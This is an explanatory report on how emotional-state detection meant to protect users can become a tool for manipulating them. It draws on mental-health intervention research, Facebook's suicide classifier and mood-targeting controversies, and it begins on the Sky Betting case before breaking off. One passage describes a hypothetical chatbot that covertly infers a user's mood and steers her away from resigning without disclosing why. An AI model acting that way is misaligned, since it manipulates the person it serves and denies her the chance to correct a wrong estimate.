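# How monitoring users' wellbeing can become a means of manipulating them

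## How wellbeing monitoring works and how it can serve another purpose

In wellbeing monitoring, an online service estimates how a user is feeling or coping and acts on the estimate. A social network may show a helpline to someone whose posts suggest despair. A gambling site may stop sending bonuses to a customer whose betting has turned erratic, and a chatbot may answer a distressed person more gently. State detection means estimating a user's emotional or mental condition from what they write, do or show. Intervention is anything the service does to the user because of that estimate. Services usually present these systems as protection. But low mood, stress or loneliness can also make a person easier to sell to or sway, so a service can use the same estimate to decide when to press them.

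### One user and one loop

Suppose Anna has depression and tends to ruminate, going over the same bad event for hours. Her phone runs a program like one described in *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* (van Genugten, Thong and colleagues, 2025). Five times a day it shows her a short questionnaire about the past three hours. On Tuesday afternoon she reports a quarrel with her sister, and her next answers show that she is ruminating about it. The program also checks whether she is busy with something else, such as driving. She is at home, so it sends her an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy (a talking treatment that works on habits of thought), chosen to fit that kind of trigger. If she had reported no stress, or had been driving, it would have sent nothing. Her answers to the next questionnaire, three hours later, give some idea of whether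 the exercise helped.

Without the details, the program does two things:

estimate = f(signals)

action = rule(estimate)

Here f is whatever turns signals into an estimate of Anna's state, from a simple questionnaire score to a complex neural network. The rule assigns an action to each possible estimate, and doing nothing counts as an action. Somebody has to choose among many possible rules, and they choose the one they expect to do best on some quantity, called the objective. For Anna's program, the objective is less rumination. Her response to the action then becomes a new signal, which closes the loop.

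Health researchers call such a program a just-in-time adaptive intervention, and they have a standard list of its parts. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes these parts for a stop-smoking study named MARS. The long-term goal is for the person to go seven days in a row without smoking by week 12, and the short-term goal is for them to have used some self-control strategy in the past hour. Every two hours of the waking day, if-then rules use the person's self-reported stress to select an easy prompt, a more demanding prompt or no prompt. A retailer could keep the stress question, the two-hour timetable and the if-then rules, but replace the goals with purchases and the prompts with discounts.

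In this health research, a state of vulnerability is a time when a person is at risk of getting worse or doing something harmful, and a state of receptivity is a time when the person is able and willing to take in support. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* applies both terms to gambling, where the aim is to reach people when they are both at risk and willing to listen. A bookmaker's marketing department would want to identify the same times to send promotions.

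*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) compares the hostile version of the loop to a thermostat, which checks the temperature against a target and switches the heater on or off. In Rosenberg's version, cameras, microphones and perhaps a heart-rate monitor measure a person's reactions, and a generative AI system uses them to pursue an "influence objective" that a sponsor can pay for. The system tries to influence the person, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. In his main example, a man wearing augmented-reality glasses overhears a couple at the next table praising their new car. The couple are simulated, and the system steers their conversation toward engines or sound systems, depending on which raises his attention. The comparison shows that the same kind of loop can be given a different target without being redesigned,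 but the scenario has not been tested by experiment and does not show that such tactics would work.

Rosenberg would ban real-time loops in which AI agents tune their own persuasive impact. A ban defined only by this mechanism would also cover HeartSteps, a research program that van Genugten and colleagues use as an example. HeartSteps is also meant to change what people do. It detects when a person has been sitting still and suggests a walk at the weekend or standing up during office hours. Any workable ban therefore has to specify the loop's purpose.

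### The same detector under two objectives

An invented example with round numbers shows how much depends on the objective. A service has 1,000 users, of whom 10% are low in mood at a given moment. It can send a user an offer for something that many people regret buying. Low users buy after 5% of offers and everyone else after 2%. If the service sends its offers at random, the success rate is

0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.3%.

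Now the service adds state detection. The detector flags 100 users, and 80 of them really are low. Offers sent to the flagged group succeed at the rate of

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 2% = 4.4%.

A service with only 100 offers to send would nearly double its sales by sending them all to people flagged as low. A protective service would use the same list to withhold offers from everyone on it, a practice called marketing suppression. The two services can share the same data, detector and possible actions (offer or no offer), and differ only in how they score the results. The table shows the expected purchases scored both ways. The sales objective adds a point for every purchase. The protective objective does the same, except that it subtracts a point for a purchase by someone who is low.

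| Group | Users | Really low | Expected purchases if all get the offer | Score under the sales objective | Score under the protective objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 80 | 4.4 | +4.4 | −3.6 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 20 | 18.6 | +18.6 | +16.6 |

If the objective is sales, the flagged users are the best prospects on the site, worth more than twice as much per offer as the rest, but if it is protection, they are the only group that should not receive offers. Assuming offers cost nothing to send, a service that withholds them from the flagged group gives up 4.4 of the 23 sales it could expect from the whole site, almost a fifth, to protect a tenth of its users.

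The example assumes that people regret buying the product. If the product were a cheap and competent counselling service, a higher purchase rate among users who feel low would be good news. A system that maximises sales would act the same way in both cases, because its objective counts only purchases, not what happens to the buyer afterwards.

In the example so far, a person wrote the rule by hand, but *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* reports a growing reliance on AI and control engineering to design decision rules for health programs. Among the methods health researchers use for this are bandit algorithms, which try the available actions, record what followed and shift toward whatever has worked best for people in a similar situation. In a health program, "worked" might mean that the person went for a walk. In the invented shop, it would mean that the person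 bought something. After 1,000 offers to flagged users and 1,000 to the rest, the algorithm would have logged about 44 purchases from flagged users and 21 from the rest, and it would start to favour sending offers to flagged users. This could happen without any employee proposing to target unhappy people, as long as the mood estimate was among the inputs and purchases were the objective.

### What the signals can reveal

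The research field behind these detectors is affective computing, which Rosalind Picard's *Affective Computing* (1997) defined as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". The definition included influence from the start, and Picard promised a chapter on ethical concerns and unwelcome uses. The book's introduction also helps to explain why estimating mood is useful. It describes studies in which people in a bad mood judged bad events more likely and good events less likely, while people in a good mood did the reverse. In another study, people wrote down words they heard, and sad listeners were more likely to write "banned" when the sound could equally have been "band". If mood shifts judgement in this way, an estimate of someone's mood is also a rough estimate of which way their judgement is leaning, though neither finding concerns shopping. Picard's larger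 argument is that ordinary good decisions depend on emotion, so appealing to feeling is not in itself a trick.

Detectors now draw on many kinds of signal. *Feeling Machines*, a position paper on emotionally responsive AI by Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025), lists language, facial expression, gesture and tone of voice. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Mechanisms of Popular Mobile Apps for Individuals With Depression* discusses voice as a marker of mood changes, and location and the number of calls and messages as clues to a person's situation. One program for people with bulimia, included in the review by van Genugten and colleagues, reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and infers bingeing, purging or fasting from the changes. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations can add months of history. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) gathered regulators, researchers and civil-society specialists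 for a workshop on such systems. Their paper, *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, names the exploitation of emotional data among the risks, based on expert judgement rather than measurements.

The clinical programs are more modest than this list suggests. Van Genugten and colleagues searched nine databases in August 2023, screened 1,419 records and found five mental health programs described as just-in-time adaptive interventions: two for bulimia and one each for depression, insomnia and stress in pregnancy. These rarely used passive sensing and relied mostly on asking people how they were. Early results on usability and effect looked positive, but the studies were small, with between 5 and an expected 264 participants, and evidence for the decision rules was missing. Patients who fill in a questionnaire at least know what information the program uses, whereas users whose typing or voice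 is analyzed may not know that a program is estimating their wellbeing.

Estimates of emotion from faces are less accurate than many vendors have implied. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for familiar pairings such as scowling with anger and smiling with happiness. A detector built on these pairings works only if people in the state usually make the face (reliability) and people in other states seldom make it (specificity). The review cites a pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the expected face in about 19% of emotional episodes on average, so software that relied on that face would miss roughly four episodes in five. There is little evidence on specificity, because most studies never recorded how often the face appeared without the emotion. In two field studies of judo fighters who had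 just won their matches, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced the smile that supposedly marks real happiness, and whether a winner was facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy he said he was.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the commercial products detect facial movements, but that inferring feelings from those movements lacks support. They also point out that no instrument can measure a person's true emotion directly, so researchers check a detector against what people report or what observers judge. The accuracy they quote is therefore agreement with those reports or judgments, which better cameras cannot change. Heart rate and skin conductance also fail to distinguish one emotion from another dependably. Professional actors are an easier test because they are trying to convey a feeling, but *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions,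 when portraying emotional states* found moderate reliability and specificity for only three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise).

These findings count against reading emotion from the face alone. People do smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, and Barrett and colleagues allow that facial movements measured together with rich context might one day support a diagnosis. Their review does not cover written language. If Anna types that she cannot see the point of getting up any more, she has already stated most of what a detector would otherwise have to infer.

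A detector too inaccurate to protect people can still be accurate enough to make money from them. In the invented example, if p is the share of flagged users who really are low, offers to the flagged group succeed at a rate of 2% + 3% × p. At p = 10%, the detector is no better than picking names at random, and the rate is the same 2.3% as before. At p = 30%, seven flags in ten are wrong, but the rate is 2.9%, about a quarter more sales per offer. The seller loses little from wrong flags, because a person wrongly flagged just gets an ordinary offer and still buys 2% of the time. In a protective service, each false positive, meaning a person flagged as being in a condition they are not in, may bring an unwanted conversation or an alarmed relative, and the rarer the condition, the larger the share of flags that will be false.

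### Manipulation, and what it is not

Using such an estimate is manipulation, as this report uses the term, when it influences a person by bypassing their judgement or exploiting a weakness in it, usually covertly. Influence is covert when the person does not know of its existence, aim or method and could not easily find out. The weakness, which this report calls a vulnerability, may be lasting, like an addiction, or temporary, like exhaustion.

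Persuasion, unlike manipulation, offers reasons that the person can examine and reject. Coercion openly restricts a person's options until only one is reasonable. Nudging changes how choices are arranged without removing any, and it starts to become manipulation when the change is hidden and relies on a bias instead of correcting one. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) draw this last distinction in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, but they are suspicious of a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level so that diners will take it without thinking.

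The working definition is close to Susser and colleagues' but differs in two ways. First, they hold that manipulation is always hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which sorts the rival accounts into bypassing reason, trickery and pressure, points out that people call guilt trips and nagging manipulative even though both are hard to miss. The working definition therefore says "usually". Second, Susser and colleagues require intention. But if the bandit algorithm learns from sales figures that users in a low mood buy more, its offers exploit low mood whether or not anyone at the company meant them to. So the working definition is based on how the influence works and leaves the question of blame for later.

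A wider definition of manipulation would cover too much. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes the usual division in bioethics, under which manipulation is everything between reasoned argument and irresistible threat. That would include a chatbot's calm tone and the colour of a helpline button.

Suppose the invented shop sends Anna its offer on the evening of the quarrel. She knows that the offer is advertising, but not that it came that evening because a detector scored her as low, so she has no reason to be more careful than usual. The method is therefore covert, even though she can see the offer itself. If she accepts the offer because she is low, and would have refused it on a better day, it meets the definition.

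### Three routes from safeguard to manipulation

Protective steering is intervention meant to keep the user from harm, and Anna's exercise program is a clear example. Such a program could turn into something else in three ways, which are worth distinguishing because a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

The data may be reused. Anna's stress scores could go to an advertiser, or to another department of the same company, while her program keeps helping her as before. The recipient does not need her answers about the quarrel to make the offer, only a record that she is low tonight. The purpose limitation rule is aimed at such reuse. Under it, an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. Reuse does at least require moving information from one place to another, which an auditor can look for.

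The objective of a monitoring system may change while all the data stay where they are. A company may change it deliberately, for instance when a new owner wants subscriptions renewed, but it can also drift. Recovery from depression is slow and hard to measure, so designers of health programs tune their rules to a short-term goal that should lead to it. In the stop-smoking study, that goal is for people to have used a strategy in the past hour. A company that wants faster feedback might instead count whether Anna opened the message, since it gets that figure many times a day. If she opens more messages on bad evenings, a rule tuned to opened messages will do best when she has many bad evenings. All five programs in the review by van Genugten and colleagues kept a clinical result as their long-term goal, so this drift is a risk in the design and not a finding about them. If it did happen,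 a rule about data sharing would not apply, because no data would have changed hands.

The protective intervention may itself be hidden, even when nobody is selling anything and the aim is still Anna's safety. She signed up for her exercise program and knows that her answers trigger its messages. Now suppose that a general-purpose chatbot estimates her mood from the way she types and, without telling her, steers her away from resigning from her job by playing down the attractions of leaving and bringing up the risks first. The advice may be sound. A friend might also tell her to wait until Monday, but would say openly that it was because she has had an awful week, and Anna could respond to that. She takes the chatbot's advice to be its ordinary view of her plan and weighs it accordingly. If the estimate is wrong, and she has been planning the move calmly for a year, she cannot correct it,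 because she does not know it exists.

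## Facebook: suicide detection and research on users' moods

In 2017 Facebook began using software to find posts by people who might be thinking of suicide. That year, an Australian newspaper obtained a document that Facebook employees had prepared for a bank about when young people feel "worthless" or "insecure". In 2012, the company had altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether the emotion in their own posts would change. All three projects depended on inferring emotion from what people wrote, but only the suicide detection system was meant to keep users safe.

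### What the suicide classifier took in

Facebook had long let people report a friend's post that worried them, and trained reviewers decided whether to offer the friend help. But friends missed many such posts or reported them too late. The company set out to find the posts itself after several users broadcast their suicides live, according to Business Insider's *Inside Facebook's suicide algorithm* (2019).

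Facebook's engineers began with a list of words and phrases that experts associate with suicide. The list worked badly because people also use those words as a joke. In Facebook (2018), the engineers give the example of someone complaining that they have so much homework they want to kill themselves. So the engineers turned to machine learning, using as training data the posts that friends had reported over the years and the reviewers' decisions on them.

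A classifier learns from positive examples (here, posts that really did express suicidal thoughts) and negative ones. Facebook had few positive examples and an almost unlimited supply of negative ones, since nearly any post would do. But a classifier trained only to tell suicidal posts from birthday greetings has little chance to learn how a real threat differs from the homework joke. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) explains that the team therefore threw out most of the negative examples and kept the posts that friends had reported and reviewers had judged harmless. This much smaller set contained many such jokes, and it made the classifier more precise.

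The first version cut posts into chunks of text and compared how often each chunk appeared in suicidal and harmless posts. Chunks typical of suicidal posts got positive weights, and those typical of harmless posts got negative ones. The model used these weights to score new posts. A second model did the same for the comments underneath, because a friend who replies "Are you OK?" has probably taken the post seriously. Engineers later added neural networks, which can detect similar meanings in different words. One was trained on individual comments under posts that reviewers had escalated as possible emergencies. People in immediate danger tended to get comments like "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts drew comments like "Call anytime".

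A final model combined the text scores with other facts about the post, such as the hour, the day of the week and whether it was on the person's own page or a friend's. Card mentions expert advice that the early morning and Sundays are common times for suicidal thoughts. In the best version, text accounted for about 80% of the result and circumstances, such as the number of reactions, for the other 20%. According to Business Insider, the system gave nearly every post a score from zero to one, with one meaning the highest likelihood of "imminent harm".

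Much of what the classifier detected was therefore other people's worry. Facebook calls friends' reports and comments its strongest signal. Relying on them is sensible, since friends know things about a person that a text model has no access to, but it means the system has less evidence when someone writes a despairing post and nobody answers.

The engineers wanted to catch as many genuine cases as possible without sending reviewers too many false alarms. These aims conflict when genuine cases are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 posts in a million show a real risk of suicide. A classifier that finds 18 of them and wrongly flags one harmless post in a thousand will send reviewers those 18 and about 1,000 harmless ones. This helps the reviewers greatly, since they could never read all million posts, but it would be disastrous if the software called the police by itself, because nearly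 all the calls would be about harmless posts.

### From a score to a police visit

When a post scored high enough, the software sent it to Facebook's Community Operations team, which also handled the reports from friends. The software put the most alarming cases first in the reviewers' queue but did not call the police itself. Rosen wrote in the November 2017 launch announcement, *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, that the reports Facebook accelerated in this way reached local authorities twice as quickly as others.

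If the post seemed harmless to the reviewer, nothing further happened. If the writer seemed at risk, the next time they opened Facebook they would see a helpline number and a prompt to contact a friend, with a suggested message. If the danger seemed immediate, the reviewer passed the case to a specialist team, whose members had backgrounds ranging from law enforcement to suicide hotlines. The first reviewer saw the post without a name, Business Insider reports, but the specialists could see more about the person. They could ask the local emergency services to make a wellness check, a visit to see whether someone is all right. Software helped locate the person so that Facebook could call the right emergency centre.

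Neither intervention looks much like manipulation. A person who sees a helpline number knows they are being offered help and can ignore it. A police visit is hard to ignore, but it is done openly. The risk with a police visit is coercion based on a mistake. Business Insider cites a case, first reported by The New York Times, in which police visited someone after an alert from Facebook. The person said they were not suicidal, but the police took them to a hospital for a mental health evaluation.

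Facebook reported over 100 of these visits in the first month (Rosen) and over 1,000 by September 2018 (Card). In November 2018, Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, gave a figure of 3,500 for the past year in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*. That is about ten a day, not counting visits that began with a report from another user. If Card and Davis were counting the same thing, well over half of the visits would have taken place in the two months or so between their statements, so Card's figure was probably far below the actual total.

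None of these visits took place in the European Union, where Facebook did not run the system because European data law requires specific consent for handling information about a person's mental health. The company introduced part of it there in November 2020. Mosseri (2020), in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, explained that software could now look for posts in the EU that probably broke the rules on suicide and self-harm, stop Facebook and Instagram from recommending them, and delete a post when it was very confident. It still could not send the post to a human reviewer so that the person could be offered help, which was arguably more important than removing the post. Mosseri, who runs Instagram, clearly agreed. He wrote that in the United States the software had found more than 80% of the accounts that staff referred to local organisations and emergency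 services between August and October that year. After talks with the British health department and data regulator, the company added human review in Britain in April 2022. Mosseri hoped then that the EU would follow soon.

The company, now called Meta, still runs the system on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Suicide prevention* describes the same sequence of detection, ranking, human review and, in serious cases, a call to the emergency services, but says only that this happens "in many countries". Instagram now also alerts parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short period. In 2026 Meta extended these alerts to conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. It also uses conversations with the chatbot to choose advertisements. According to Engadget's *Meta will alert parents if their teens discuss self harm*,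 a dedicated AI system flags the conversation and a member of staff reads it before Meta sends an alert. If the reader is unsure what the teenager meant, Meta still sends the alert. The company is also building a way to contact emergency services about both children's and adults' conversations with the chatbot.

Alerting parents when in doubt is easy to defend because a missed case could end in death. It also produces more false positives, and some teenagers are in distress partly because of a parent.

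### What Facebook would not publish

Mason Marks, a doctor and a research fellow at the Yale and New York University law schools, wanted to know how many of the 3,500 visits were to people in danger. Facebook would not tell him, nor would it give the system's accuracy rate. Davis replied that too much detail could allow people to "play games with the system". Marks also worried that even users who were never flagged might come to fear a visit from the police and stop talking openly about suicide.

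Her reply is a poor reason to keep the outcomes secret, because a hoaxer learns nothing useful from knowing that, say, police found someone in crisis on 40% of visits. It would be a good reason to keep the classifier's weights secret, since someone who knew them could write a fake emergency or disguise a real one. But Facebook had already published a lot about the signals, including sample comments and the use of the time of day. Perhaps the company did not have the outcome data, because the police had no duty to report back, but in that case Facebook did not know how well its system worked either.

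The totals are not enough to answer Marks's question, because they measure Facebook's actions but not the results. Facebook could report 3,500 visits whether its system had saved 2,000 people or sent police to 3,400 confused or frightened users.

A reply to Marks in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* defends the system. It argues that friends and relatives also make mistakes when they report someone, so the algorithm does not have to be much better than they are to be an improvement. It also argues that, since nobody applies medical privacy rules to a friend who calls the police, applying them to Facebook "for doing the same thing better" would be a mistake.

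I think the first half of this argument is correct but incomplete, and its author admits to having no idea how effective the algorithm is.

The missing figures would show whether the system detects suicide risk better than friends do. The comparison also leaves out the fact that a friend does not keep a score for everybody in the country or sell advertising.

A Facebook representative told Business Insider that the company deleted scores after 30 days if they were too low to need review. The company did not answer when asked how long it kept higher scores, and in what form. American health privacy law covers hospitals and insurers, and did not apply to health information that Facebook had inferred from posts. Users could not opt out of the scanning. A spokeswoman, Emily Cain, said that "by using Facebook, you are opting into" it.

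### The news feed experiment

Facebook had relied on this idea of consent before, with worse results. In June 2014, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported an experiment that the company had run for one week in January 2012, in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Kramer worked at Facebook at the time of the study, and Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University. The researchers wanted to know whether people pick up emotions from their friends' posts without direct contact. Facebook itself also wanted to know whether emotional posts are more engaging.

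Facebook's algorithm always leaves some of friends' posts out of a person's news feed, and for the experiment the researchers changed which ones. They picked users at random and split them between two parallel tests, one with fewer positive posts and one with fewer negative posts. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a negative list. Each time a person loaded the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. The missing posts still appeared on friends' own pages, and private messages were unaffected.

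Removing positive posts also shortens a feed, which might affect people by itself. Each test therefore had a control group whose members lost a similar share of posts at random. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts, so a person who lost a tenth of their positive posts lost 4.68% of the feed, and the proper comparison was with someone who lost 4.68% regardless of content.

The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own updates, which totalled about 122 million words. The table gives the differences from the control groups.

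| Posts removed from the feed | Positive words (percentage points) | Negative words (percentage points) | Total words written, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 | 96.7% |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 | 99.7% |

People's words shifted slightly in the direction of what they saw. When their feeds showed fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. The average update was about 40 words long, so this meant one fewer positive word in every 25 updates or so. The largest standardised effect was 0.02, which means the gap between the groups was a fiftieth of the normal spread between individuals.

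Kramer and colleagues argue that such effects still matter at Facebook's scale, where they would come to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. The arithmetic is right, but that total consists of tiny changes spread across many people, and the experiment gives no reason to think that it made any particular person miserable. Nor does it establish that moods changed, since someone whose friends seem subdued may hold back a cheerful remark out of tact. Kramer and colleagues point out that mere imitation cannot explain why removing negative posts led to more positive words, but tact could explain it quite well.

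The drop in writing is easier to interpret. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words, a much bigger change than any in the emotional content. A company that wanted people to post more would therefore have a reason to keep the feed cheerful, so in this case its commercial interest is roughly compatible with improving users' mood.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the danger described in the previous section than its reputation suggests. Facebook chose people by user ID rather than by mood, so the results cannot show whether sad people are easier to influence. The experiment does show that the company could alter the emotional content of hundreds of thousands of people's feeds and measure the response without their noticing, though the influence was small.

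The dispute that followed was mostly about consent. Kramer and colleagues had written that all users gave informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Many readers disagreed, and the journal's editor-in-chief responded in July with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014).

 

Verma, the editor, explained how the study had passed every check. Cornell's ethics board had decided that it had no authority over the project because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects. The journal requires authors to follow those rules, but the rules did not forbid academics to use data that a company had already collected. Verma stood by the decision to publish, but said he was concerned that Facebook might not have fully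 respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

Each institution had a defensible reading of its own rules, but nobody asked the 689,003 people whether they wanted to take part. The researchers' roles were also less separate than Cornell's decision implies. According to the paper, Kramer alone ran the experiment and analysed the data, but all three authors designed it.

### The document prepared for a bank

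Unlike the news feed experiment, the next controversy involved an advertiser. On 1 May 2017, The Australian's *Facebook targets ‘insecure’ young people* revealed a 23-page confidential document that two senior Facebook executives in Australia had prepared for one of the country's four largest banks. The document covered 6.4 million people in Australia and New Zealand: high-school students (average age 16), older students (21) and young workers (26). According to the newspaper, Facebook could work out from posts, pictures and other activity when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "useless" or a "failure", and could pinpoint "moments when young people need a confidence boost". Other passages dealt with body confidence and losing weight.

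Facebook first apologised, promised an investigation and spoke of possible disciplinary action. The newspaper took this as an admission that it was wrong to target children in this way, but in the words it quoted, the company admitted only that the research had not gone through the review Facebook requires for sensitive data about young people. Facebook then published a firmer reply. *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) calls the article's premise misleading and states that "Facebook does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state." The company said the analysis used anonymous and aggregated data, was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and had never been used to target advertisements.

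Knowing the typical moods of a group is different from knowing how one person feels at a given moment. In one passage the newspaper quotes, Monday to Thursday is for "building confidence" and the weekend is for "broadcasting achievements". An advertiser could act on that without any individual mood data, by buying advertisements aimed at 16-year-olds and running them from Monday to Thursday. This would exploit a pattern of insecurity in the group, but it would not be state detection, which concerns one user at one time. Telling the bank which teenagers felt worthless on a given night would be much worse, and this is the practice the newspaper's opening sentence describes. The passages it quotes show that Facebook studied young people's emotions and offered the results to an advertiser, but they do not show a working tool for reaching individuals by mood.

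Sarah Wynn-Williams, who joined Facebook in 2011 and worked on its policy team, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company could identify when teenagers aged 13 to 17 felt worthless or helpless and that it shared this with advertisers. An excerpt in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state* includes her best-known example, a girl who deletes a selfie and then sees an advertisement for a beauty product. Answering senators' written questions in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, Wynn-Williams (2025) wrote that emotional targeting was "widespread throughout my years at Meta". By her account, the company combined posts (including deleted ones), photographs, private conversations and data bought from brokers to work out people's emotional states, then sold advertisers access to people in those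 states.

The three accounts compare as follows.

| | Did Facebook estimate young users' emotions? | Could advertisers reach people by emotion? | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Australian | Yes, in real time | Yes | The leaked document |
| Facebook | Only in anonymous, aggregated form | No | The company's own statement |
| Wynn-Williams | Yes, for individuals | Yes, and it was widespread | Her experience, a marketing article and a patent application |

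Wynn-Williams was close to the executives and can speak with authority about how they discussed emotional targeting. She writes that they worried about the public learning of it, and that she cannot recall them worrying about the teenagers. She is less well placed to explain how the advertising software worked, and the two documents she cites do not show this. One is 2016 marketing research on how brands can "tap into emotions", which advertisers have always tried to do. The other is a patent application on inferring personality traits such as emotional stability, but such traits differ from passing moods, and companies patent many things they never build. She is also in a legal dispute with Meta, which she sued in June 2026. Her account may still be true, but it comes from one witness and needs records from the advertising side to back it up.

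Some records did emerge from another part of the company when Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, published messages that Facebook employees had exchanged at the time. One employee mentioned a list of research topics that included young mothers and their emotional state, and later called the matter a slippery slope because there was "some level" of behavioural targeting. In an exchange about how to answer The Australian, Joel Kaplan, the head of public policy, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it did not target people based on insecurity or how they felt. Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

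Grassley concludes that the public denial "appears misleading". That seems fair, but the exchange does not prove that the targeting took place, only that a privacy executive could not rule it out. The denial was also narrower than it sounded. Facebook said that it did not offer tools for targeting by emotional state. This could be literally true if advertisers had no option to select insecure users, even while the company's software, set to find the people most likely to respond, learned to show certain advertisements to people who felt low. The bandit algorithm in the previous section's invented shop did this without anyone's instruction. Nobody has shown that Facebook's software did the same, but if it did, that would explain why the executive could not give Kaplan the assurance he wanted.

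Meta has answered the allegations by pointing to its 2017 statement. In September 2025, Senators Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley noted that the company had not questioned the accuracy of the messages (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta’s Emotional Targeting of Children*). Six months later, they complained that Meta had still not fully answered their questions (Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley, 2026).

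### What the 2026 trials added

Lawsuits can force companies to release documents when letters from senators cannot, and in 2026 Meta faced several trials over harm to young users. In Los Angeles, a jury found for a young woman who had sued Meta and Google over her use of Instagram and YouTube. One of her lawyers later described the evidence to the Senate in *Testimony of Rachel Lanier* (Lanier, 2026). An internal Meta diagram listed the groups most at risk from a cycle of unhealthy use and worsening mental health: adolescents, girls and women, people with existing mental health problems and people on low incomes. In an internal chat from October 2023, an employee wrote that the core algorithm was optimising for views and sessions for teenagers, as it did for everyone else.

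The other trials produced similar documents. Swift (2026) reported in *NM expert details Meta's zeal to 'acquire teens' in testimony* that an expert witness for the state of New Mexico showed the jury documents suggesting that Meta had targeted children aged 10 to 12 and young teenagers for their higher "lifetime value". In a federal trial in Oakland in August, exhibits included a 2016 email giving Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. The 29 states suing Meta there also showed documents about how few teenagers had adopted Instagram's safety tools, MLex (2026) reported.

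These exhibits concern how young people were when they joined, how long they stayed and how well Meta protected them. They don't cover advertisements timed to a teenager's mood, so they neither confirm Wynn-Williams's account nor count against it. They are better evidence about the company's objective. If Instagram's goal in 2016 was to increase the time teenagers spent on it, an algorithm designed for that goal would tend to use whatever kept them there, which may have included low mood. Lanier chose her exhibits to make a case, but the employee's remark about the core algorithm is hard to read in any other way.

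Brian Boland, a former Facebook vice president, testified in Los Angeles that Meta could have used its AI to identify teenagers at risk and step in. According to Lanier, it did not. That cannot be literally true, because Facebook had used AI to detect and respond to suicidal posts since 2017. Boland presumably meant teenagers with the more common problem of being unable to stop scrolling. Intervening with them would have reduced viewing time, whereas showing a helpline panel to a few people in crisis hardly affected it.

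### Whether suicide scores reached advertisers

There is no public evidence that they did. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), an article in two Yale law journals, lists the transfer of sensitive data to advertisers and data brokers as a possible risk of such systems, not as something that had occurred. The Australian's document, Wynn-Williams's answers and the messages that Grassley published concern other data or other parts of the company.

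Using the suicide scores to target advertising would also have made little commercial sense. The suicide classifier looked for a rare emergency, and few advertisers would want to appear beside one. The feelings in the bank's document were milder and more common, and millions of young people have them in an ordinary week. An advertising team could have found them by running its own analysis on the same posts, without the suicide team's scores. Keeping those scores entirely separate from advertising would therefore protect people from only one misuse of one list, and the company could still build other detectors to run on the same posts.

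By 2017 Facebook could estimate from a person's posts whether they were in danger, and could also describe to an advertiser when young people felt insecure. Internal rules determined whether anything passed between the two kinds of work, and the bank's document had already bypassed one of them, the review for sensitive research. To check the separation, an outsider would need to know which teams could open the suicide scores, how long the company kept them and what information the advertising software used. Journalists asked about storage and got only a partial answer. European regulators had more success, since Facebook held back the human review of flagged posts in Europe while it negotiated with them, but this didn't limit what the company did elsewhere. Grassley asked for the company's records on advertising by emotional state in April 2025. He was still asking for a full response in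 July 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026).

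## Sky Betting: one gambler scored for both value and risk

No outsider has been able to compare Facebook's suicide scores with the information its advertising software used, but a lawsuit in England made a roughly similar comparison possible for a gambling company. A self-described recovering gambling addict, whom the courts call RTM to protect his privacy, sued Sky Betting and Gaming, an online bookmaker and casino, over the marketing it sent him from early 2017 to around the end of 2018. During that time, the company's marketing models rated him a valuable customer, while its system for detecting harm never rated him risky enough for the marketing to stop.

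RTM won in the High Court in January 2025 but lost in the Court of Appeal in April 2026. The Supreme Court has since allowed part of a further appeal, to be heard, and other parts of his claim still need a trial. No court has made a final ruling that Sky Betting used his data unlawfully.

### How gambling firms look for harm

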